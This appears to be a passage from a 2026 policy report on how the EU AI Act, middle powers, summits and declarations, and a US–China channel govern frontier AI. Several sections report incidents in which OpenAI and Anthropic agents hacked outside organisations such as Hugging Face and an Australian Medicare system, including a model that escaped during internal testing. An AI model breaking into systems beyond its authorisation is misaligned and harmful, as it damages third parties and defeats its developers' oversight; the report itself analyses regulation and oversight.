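The AI Office usually starts with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these requests are legally binding and that a company risks a fine for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answer isn't enough, the office can evaluate the model. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must provide access, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond before it faces a fine.

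The Act caps fines for model developers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The better-known 7% cap applies to practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. By the market-access calculation described earlier, it would rather pay that once than accept a demand that cost it 10% of its revenue. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. This is the greater threat, because the company could then lose its European sales.

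The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began. UK AISI, which has no laws to enforce, already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024.

METR has a contract to advise the European Commission on loss of control. The Commission has also recruited a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, including citizens of the UK, Canada, the United States and China, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. In September, the Commission told reporters that it was building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself.

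### The first four months of enforcement

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 August | The AI Office sends its first binding requests for information |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents |
| 2 December | A ban begins on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |

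The Commission's August requests came in two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead says that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably correct about the split, so the safety inquiry probably covers far fewer companies than Arab48 suggests.

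Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. "Investigating" may be too strong a word, because Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that it was "also possible" to open investigations, which implies that the Commission had not yet opened one.

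The November questions covered the number of incidents, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports but that her officials still lacked an overall picture. They had learned of some cases from the press. She thought this was partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

By early December the Commission had announced no fine, compulsory evaluation or restriction under the AI Act for any general-purpose model. Four months is a short time to complete such a case, but the delay means nobody knows whether the Commission would take a frontier model off the market, or whether a developer would believe a threat to do so.

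### Whether the rules cover a test that goes wrong

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the first legal argument is likely to be over whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Some lawyers say it doesn't. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

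The companies could dispute this, particularly because Hugging Face is an American company. Even if the Commission won, the official's interpretation would give it authority over a model only after the model had escaped the company. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which is hard to reconcile with the official's answer.

That would be a serious gap in a law meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 all began with internal use.

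### Looking for changes in what developers do

Several other rules and promises could explain the same changes in conduct:

| When | What began |
|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks, and other companies promised to do so in Seoul |
| August 2025 | The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied, but without penalties |
| January 2026 | California's Senate Bill 53 took effect |
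| August 2026 | The EU could enforce its duties |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |

The EU's AI Act did not create the best-known safety frameworks, which existed before its duties applied, but it may have made them harder to abandon. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents, so a company that improved its framework or incident reporting in 2026 could have been responding to California's law, the EU's or both. Most of the leading American developers are based in California and would still be subject to its law if they left the European market. New York's law has similar requirements, and companies may already have begun to prepare for it.

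Differences between the laws may help separate their effects. California's law covers catastrophic risks, such as weapons that could kill many people, while the EU's list of risks also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. If a developer began to test every new model for manipulation after August 2025, that would be better evidence of European influence than new tests for biological weapons. There is little public evidence of such a change so far.

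Incident reporting offers a stronger case. OpenAI and Anthropic now send reports to a European regulator, and the Act gives them a legal reason to, but the reports have left the regulator with incomplete information. Within three weeks of the first requests, OpenAI set new deadlines for disclosing incidents, but it has credited its new practice to the Australian experience and better monitoring.

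Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators two weeks after the Commission asked developers about independent testing. This timing is also weak evidence of the Commission's influence, because the summer's break-ins had given every developer a reason to invite more scrutiny and Anthropic was already working with outside testers.

The Act has had no visible effect on model releases. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a month after the Commission gained its powers, and there is no public sign that the AI Office delayed the launch or required new safeguards. European rules also don't appear as a cause in public accounts of the ten decisions described earlier. Private conversations could have changed something, but the Commission declined to discuss particular models or their availability in the EU.

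There is also no clear evidence that frontier developers have withheld models from Europe because of the EU's AI Act. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features out of the EU for a time in 2024 and 2025, but it blamed a competition law. And withholding a feature would protect only Europeans, unless the developer also changed it for everyone else.

Access to a model does not by itself show the Act's influence either. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before the powers began, according to Agence Europe. Virkkunen said at the time that access would become mandatory where necessary from August 2026. It would be much better evidence if a developer first refused European testers access and then granted it.

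### Whether European rules spread

European privacy law changed how companies handled data far outside Europe, which scholars call the Brussels Effect. Once companies had rebuilt their data systems to comply, keeping a second, weaker system for other countries made little sense. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether this will happen again with AI.

Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by market, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller documents at little extra cost. He makes a partial exception for frontier models, since safety rules might eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) is more optimistic because the Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to each product built on it, so customising them for each market would be expensive. If she is right, the Code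 would become the worldwide standard for companies that sign it.

Both arguments can be right about different duties:

| What the developer has to do | Could it confine the benefit to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Send documents to the AI Office | Yes |
| Report incidents to the AI Office | Mostly, unless officials share the reports |
| Filter dangerous requests | Yes, by using weaker filters elsewhere |
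| Publish a summary of training data | No, because anyone can read it |
| Protect the model weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere |
| Train dangerous abilities out of the model | Only by keeping a separate version for other markets |

The duties that spread most easily are therefore also among the most useful for reducing severe risk. A laboratory that secured its weights to comply with the EU's AI Act would also make them safer for people in Brazil. But this is a prediction based on incentives. There would be evidence of the Act's worldwide influence only if a developer strengthened its security because of it, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights.

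### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab and colleagues give the fullest account of what other middle powers have done. They chose the nineteen countries and the EU in their August 2026 study to cover a spread of regions, and considered which languages the team could read. They also scored each jurisdiction on factors such as its economy, computing resources and diplomacy, to check that the sample covered a wide range. Kenya scored lowest and France highest. The sample is not random, so its percentages don't describe middle powers in general.

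The team searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. They looked for four kinds of rule:

- duties to assess large-scale risks
- duties to test models or check claims about them
- bans, including any means of detecting breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

For each rule, the researchers recorded who had to act, its legal force and the consequences of not complying. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing. AI tools helped extract much of the material, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

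The search found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) were binding. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own, and the EU and Brazil together had more than half of the total.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Whom they reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 26 | Model developers, among others |
| Brazil | 18 | Mainly courts, election campaigns and people subject to criminal law |
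| UK | 12 | People and companies under two laws on online safety and crime, but no model developer as such |
| South Korea | 8 | AI businesses, including model developers |
| Japan | 0 | Nobody by law, though officials expect companies to follow guidance |

The gap is clearest in testing. The study found 136 provisions on testing and verification, but only six were binding, and only two of those applied to the model's developer. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI law. Schwab and colleagues count the Korean provision here, but they write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers. Either way, at most two of the twenty jurisdictions impose such a duty.

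Most of the 136 provisions let organisations test their own systems. Very few specify what result counts as a failure, and only two mention testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the central question for biological weapons. Only EU law requires developers to report serious incidents.

Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was almost certain to cover them well, a bias they acknowledge. They also studied the text of the rules rather than how companies behave. A Japanese expert told them that companies read a ministry's guidance as "obey", so Japan's rules may work better than the zero in the table suggests.

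Most of these countries already govern how people use AI rather than how companies build it, as Leicht advises. They regulate its use in banking, courts, election campaigns and government purchasing, where officials had authority before general-purpose AI existed. These rules do more for resilience than for the safety of the models themselves, and a bank regulator may not hear about a dangerous failure that doesn't involve a bank.

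### Pressure on Brussels and a missing law in London

The Trump administration has been openly hostile to European technology rules. When the Commission announced an €890 million competition fine against Google in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. A group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its AI powers early anyway. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that groups were still asking EU leaders to support full enforcement in late November.

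The Google case also shows that American threats do not always work. The Commission had fined Google, and in September the company changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. But the case concerned competition, and the American government might resist more strongly over a frontier model that it regards as important to national security.

The EU has also postponed part of the AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, until December 2027, and the rules for AI in products, such as medical devices and toys, until August 2028. Legal 500 says the official reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The EU may also have wanted to avoid a fight with Washington, but the Omnibus did not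 postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so it is poor evidence that the EU has given in on frontier AI. The Omnibus also added the ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes that began in December. Breaking that ban can cost a company up to 7% of its turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

The Omnibus did weaken the model rules slightly by removing the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU. If Meta continues to refuse the Code, the Commission will have to rely on the Act's broader wording.

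Britain has much more testing experience than Brussels but no comparable law. The Labour government came to power in 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill. In October it said only that it would consider a law on reporting serious AI incidents.

British law would not have required OpenAI to respond to UK AISI's warnings about GPT-6 Astra. A new law could give the institute a right of access and require companies to answer its findings in writing. It might also damage the friendly relations the institute depends on, particularly if the US government objected, but goodwill has already proved an unreliable basis for testing.

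### What a single country could do

South Korea shows that a single country can write duties for frontier developers. Its threshold is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside the Korean class. Korea's AI law doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. It also didn't create a system for reporting serious incidents, though officials were consulting on a rule that might add one. There is no evidence yet that a foreign developer has changed a model to comply.

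Korea and other mid-sized countries have much less leverage than the EU because their markets are smaller. If a country that accounts for 2% of a developer's revenue threatens to fine it 3% of its worldwide turnover, the developer could lose less by leaving than by paying the fine. Setting fines at the same percentage as the EU therefore doesn't give a smaller country the same leverage, and it would probably need partners before it could demand expensive changes to a model.

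Demands that are easier to meet are more realistic. Once a developer has written an incident report for the European Union, sending a copy to Australia or Canada takes almost no extra work. A country could require that copy, along with notice of any incident affecting its own systems, and set the penalty for not complying low enough that developers would have no reason to leave its market. Under such a law, Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach in August, when OpenAI found the breach in its records, rather than in September. The country would also need people who could understand the reports. Canada already has an institute that could do this, but no law requiring developers to report serious incidents to it.

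## What summits and declarations have produced

Countries too small to set conditions for frontier developers alone need partners, and governments have looked for them mainly at summits. The table lists the main steps since 2023 and the results of each as of early December 2026.

| Date | Text, and who led it | Who signed | Main promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration (UK) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Study frontier risks together | A shared scientific report and early testing agreements |
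| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (South Korea and UK) | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish safety frameworks | 12 frameworks by 2025 |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement (France and India) | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No limits on frontier models |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration (India) | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Wider access to AI | No limits on frontier models |
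| June 2026 | G7 statement at Evian (France) | G7 leaders | Study effects on finance and jobs | Work for officials |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (Norway and Finland) | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Testing before release, and perhaps a UN institution | No institution yet |
| September 2026 | Super Intelligence Dialogue (US and China) | The two governments | Talks and an incident channel | A spoken understanding on military AI |
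| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call (France) | 6 countries and 10 companies, among others | Shared evaluation methods and shutdown mechanisms | Too early to tell |

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. Pouget (2024) writes in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the summit, with strong American support, helped set the tone for the global conversation and drew attention to misuse and loss of control. China also signed the declaration. Of the later texts in the table that deal mainly with frontier risk, only the bilateral agreement of September 2026 is backed by both the United States and China.

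The declaration was not binding, but the meeting had practical results. Governments commissioned the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. A smaller group of governments, excluding China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of those developers had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the early access they had promised.

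South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024, in Seoul and online. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds, meaning the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit in France. That summit ended without agreed thresholds, and governments still had none in late 2026. The promises companies made in Seoul had more effect and are the best test of what a summit can do.

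France and India chaired the Paris summit of February 2025. Unlike earlier summit statements, its final statement dealt mostly with access, sustainability and jobs. China and India signed it, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

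CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that many groups that had welcomed the Bletchley summit were extremely disappointed by the French one. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign the declaration, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". A host can therefore take a subject off the agenda as easily as put it on, and France used this influence in 2025 in the opposite direction from Britain in 2023.

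More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from India's summit in February 2026, the most of any summit. The declaration dealt much more with spreading AI's benefits than with limiting the most capable models. Separately, some developers voluntarily promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Such testing could expose weak safeguards like those the Network found in Japanese and Kiswahili, but the declaration does not oblige a developer that finds such weaknesses to delay a model.

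### What companies did after Seoul

The sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explaining how it would keep its models below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model that it could not keep below those thresholds.

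METR counted twelve published frameworks in 2025, ten from the original sixteen companies and two from later signatories, Magic and Nvidia. The other eight of the twenty signatories, including Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu, had published nothing that METR counted. None of the eight was among the American companies with the most advanced models.

Three of the twelve companies clearly would have written their frameworks without the Seoul summit, because they published them before it opened. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its own four days before Seoul and may have had the summit in mind.

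The other nine are better evidence of influence. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their documents in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline, and some cited the Seoul commitments in them. When companies act just before a promised date and cite the promise as a reason, that is close to the best evidence one can expect that the promise changed what they did. South Korea and Britain convened the meeting and obtained the promise with help from the White House, which had already secured voluntary safety promises from American developers in 2023 and supported both summits.

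The Seoul summit may only have brought forward frameworks that the largest developers would soon have needed anyway, since the EU's duties on general-purpose models and California's law took effect six and eleven months after the summit's deadline. But the drafters of those rules could draw on existing frameworks. Without the summit, California's legislators would have had fewer examples to copy, and more companies would probably have complained that the idea was untried.

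A framework is useful only if it is demanding and the company follows it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still score only 52%. Most companies did not put a number on how much risk they would tolerate, and most did not say what level of capability would make them pause development. The second omission matters most here because the companies had included pausing in their promises in Seoul.

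SaferAI, whose staff did the scoring, campaigns for stricter risk management. An aviation-style standard is also bound to make a young industry look bad. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do.

The evidence about companies' conduct is less systematic. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first, brief account of the model's safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. xAI met the February deadline with a draft framework and promised a finished version within three months, but took about six. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming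 that the risk had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. The revision still weakens a promise that was meant to hold under competition.

None of these companies was penalized, because the commitments include no penalties. The parliamentarians' letter does show that a voluntary promise can be useful, because the promise gave politicians in a middle power a published standard by which to criticize an American company, even though they could not enforce it.

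The 2026 decisions to hold models back are a harder test of the Seoul summit's influence. OpenAI paused some training partly because Astra might have reached "Critical", a threshold in the company's own framework, so frameworks can affect such decisions. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the other American company that held back models or training on its own initiative that year, had both written their frameworks before Seoul. The frameworks that Seoul probably did produce, at companies such as Meta, Amazon and xAI, don't appear in public accounts of any such decision. The summit was therefore more successful at spreading a good practice to companies that lacked it than at changing what the most cautious companies did.

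### The G7 and the United Nations

Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its own Hiroshima process. The OECD later added a reporting scheme in which companies publish answers about how they follow the code. The scheme makes companies' claims easier to compare, but nobody checks them independently.

The June 2026 summit at Evian, France, came days after the American export order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. At a working lunch with technology executives on 17 June, OpenAI's Sam Altman said countries needed an "international forum" to draw up rules. European Commission President Ursula von der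 Leyen argued for access on commercial grounds, saying it was in the "mutual interest" of Americans and Europeans for both to use the best models safely, since their financial systems are connected (The National, 2026).

In a more modest joint statement, the leaders tasked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, Euronext reports. European complaints may have helped end the American order thirteen days after the lunch, but no public account credits the G7.

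The UN has wider membership and slower procedures. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and writes an annual summary of the evidence, which does not recommend policies or cover military uses. Governments and others discuss that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs write a summary, but the Dialogue has no power to bind anyone.

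The panel resembles Bengio's report but has a mandate from the whole UN membership, which could make it more persuasive in countries that had no part in the Bletchley summit. In September 2026, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" and called on governments to adapt them, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked frontier laboratories and safety institutes to send the panel their experts. The request made sense because the companies and a few institutes hold the best evidence about unreleased models, and the panel can't compel them to share it.

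France also brought AI to the Security Council on 23 September. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for loss of control, and a system for reporting incidents of global importance. A permanent member can veto any binding resolution, so the Council was unlikely to produce more than proposals while the American government opposed international rules.

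### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days earlier, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had launched their own text in New York, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). News reports gave at least three different figures for the number of signatories. The launch version lists 22, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

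This explains most of the disagreement between the published counts. Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 political leaders, The Straits Times counted Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries, and both are right. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The extra country was probably Austria, which is not on the launch list but is named as a signatory in Kosmo's *KI außer Kontrolle?*. If LaForge and Orr's later figure of more than 30 leaders refers to this text, about ten more had joined by then.

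France, Britain, Japan and India did not sign the September text. ChannelNews suggests that France may have had no objection in principle but preferred to lead its own text. That explanation is consistent with France convening the Security Council meeting that week and launching the Paris Call seven weeks later. The Paris Call lists the September text among the efforts it builds on, though that does not make France a signatory.

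The signatories make separate requests of companies, governments and UN members:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

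The request to companies is for "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make testing compulsory; a company can only promise to test its models. Eight of the 20 countries at launch are EU members and already have the AI Act, under which an office in Brussels can demand evaluations. For most of the others, the quickest way to get mandatory testing would be to require it in their own law, which the statement does not commit them to do.

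Støre compared the possible institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the text creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times notes, so governments would have to negotiate both. The failure to produce shared thresholds after Seoul suggests this would be difficult even among friendly states.

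The signatories also include few of the middle powers with the most leverage. The Netherlands, home of ASML, is the only signatory at the centre of advanced chip supply. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are absent from the launch list, as is Britain, which has the best-funded testing institute. A coalition of these countries would have much more to bargain with than the current one, but its members might also be more afraid of offending Washington, which could explain some of the absences.

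Matthias Spielkamp, director of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, raised a different objection in the agency report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, published by cash.ch. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and thought the threat of prison or billion-euro penalties would soon end reckless behaviour. Enforcement would be faster, at least in Europe, where a regulator already has powers it has barely used. But his plan depends mostly on the American government, and Norway or Kenya could do little to carry it out.

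Several companies announced safety measures in the same weeks, but these don't show that the statement worked. According to The Straits Times, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for frontier development on 14 September, and Anthropic announced a partnership on independent evaluation on 18 September. OpenAI published its proposals on the day of the launch. Some of the companies had acted before the statement, and the signatories welcomed "recently launched initiatives" in it. Both groups were responding to the same alarming events that summer.

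### The Paris Call

Macron's text went further in one respect, because developers signed it alongside governments. He gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video on 9 November. According to ABC Color, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK also took part. Five of them signed, but Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK were not on the first list of signatories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States but did not sign. The list of participants includes the UN and the OECD but not the EU, the only body with powers to enforce detailed rules on frontier models.

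The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies as signatories: Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil-society groups also signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that Google and Meta did not. Amazon and xAI didn't sign either, though all four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, as had a Chinese developer. France therefore got fewer of the most important companies to sign in 2026 than South Korea and Britain had two and a half years earlier.

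The declaration is new in that governments and developers signed the same text and made promises to each other. The French presidency called it the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response, which is generous given what companies had already promised in Seoul.

The companies promised to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build ways to shut them down. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, which could help employees who see dangers that outside testers would miss. They also agreed to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. Everyone agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

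The Network's first joint test showed that three institutes could get three different scores from the same model. A repository could help outsiders see why if it included the instructions, limits and scoring method for each result. The text gives the Network a role in making results comparable, which is the sort of technical work its members do well. It doesn't specify who decides whether a finding is too sensitive to publish. If developers could decide this themselves, they might withhold the results that most needed attention.

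Other promises add little to what the companies had already accepted. Anthropic and OpenAI had each pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, and both publish system cards for major models. Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. EU law already requires this. There may be few standards to comply with in the United States, where the federal government relies on voluntary testing. Canada has no binding safety law for frontier developers either.

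Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée gave no timetable and no sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the text lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc reports that it sets no shared limits on risk. The missing timetable may do more damage than the missing sanctions. The Seoul commitments had no sanctions either, but they required each company to publish a specific document by a set date, and several companies hurried to meet the deadline. The Paris signatories have given outsiders little comparable to check. Setting a date for the first entries in the repository would take almost no effort and would show who was serious.

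The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas in which signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian government's copy leaves the word out. This may be just an editing slip, but verification is also one of the harder things to agree on, because it implies that somebody checks whether a company or state has kept its promises.

Japan's reservations suggest why a stricter text would have lost support. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi favoured more exchanges on risk assessment and offered the expertise of Japan's institute, but said that states could take different approaches to supervising models. Japan relies mainly on guidance, so binding duties would not suit it. Japan did not sign even the milder text that Macron settled for.

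### The channel between Washington and Beijing

While other governments were collecting signatures for declarations, the United States and China made their own arrangement. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in late September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next meeting was due by November, but that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

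Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a working channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital.

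The first of Triolo's steps may be the hardest. A government can only pass on what it knows, and in 2026 even the companies often learned of incidents late, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. A channel that depended on their reports would be too slow for a crisis that developed in hours.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. In a speech in New York nine days earlier, Bessent had raised hopes of an exchange of testing methods. Sputnik, a Russian state agency, quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* relays a similar account from The Hindu.

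The only known result was the understanding about human involvement in major military operations, which Bessent described to CNBC after the meeting. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

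The evidence for the agreement is one American official's description of a conversation, partly supported by a general remark from the other side. Public accounts of the meeting do not describe any exchange of testing methods or show that the incident channel had begun to work, though officials may have done more in private. Experts had told VOA beforehand that a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would count as success, but no such exchange has been publicly reported.

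The understanding also has a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House recorded that agreement in writing. The new version covers more kinds of military action but is less firm. The two governments had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Biden left office. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

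No other state had a recorded part in any of this, which fits the claim that the great powers decide. The arrangement still has a gap. Washington might use the new channel to warn Beijing if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese server, but nothing in the arrangement would oblige anyone to tell Canberra if the agent broke into an Australian one, as happened in June. Shared incident reporting, which both the September and November declarations seek, would also cover people whom the bilateral channel leaves out.

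### China's organisation and Britain's turn in the chair

China has also been building its own forum. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be headquartered in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology. That offer could appeal to governments that have no frontier models and worry more about being left behind than about losing control of AI.

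Countries that join may gain training, equipment or access to Chinese models. They are unlikely to gain much say over how Chinese developers build those models, since Beijing founded the organisation and can regulate its own companies without it. There is no public sign so far that the organisation has set a safety requirement for a frontier model. Membership gives middle powers another option when they bargain with Washington. Kazakhstan has gone furthest in pursuing more than one option, since it belongs to both the American-led and Chinese-led groupings and signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement.

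Britain has chosen to work through the G20 instead. Chatham House reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to leading work on a global AI agreement in his September speech to the UN General Assembly. He plans to make AI a central topic when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. At the Paris meeting, he offered the expertise of UK AISI. The choice of the G20 helps explain why Britain signed neither declaration, though it could have signed both and still pursued its own plan.

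The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and India, none of which signed either text. But its leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus, so any of the three can block wording it dislikes. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In 2025 the G20 adopted a declaration in Johannesburg without the United States, which did not attend. Britain could try the same with AI, but the declaration would lack the support of the country that hosts most frontier developers, as the two earlier texts do.

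A narrow proposal would have a better chance than a global agreement. The United States and China have already accepted, in principle, that one country should warn another when an AI system causes a serious incident. Britain could ask them to extend that warning to any G20 member whose systems an AI agent has entered, using a common form and a deadline measured in days. Developers already have to send such reports to the European Commission. American officials could agree to the proposal without accepting any limit on what their companies build.

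## How smaller states affected nuclear arms control

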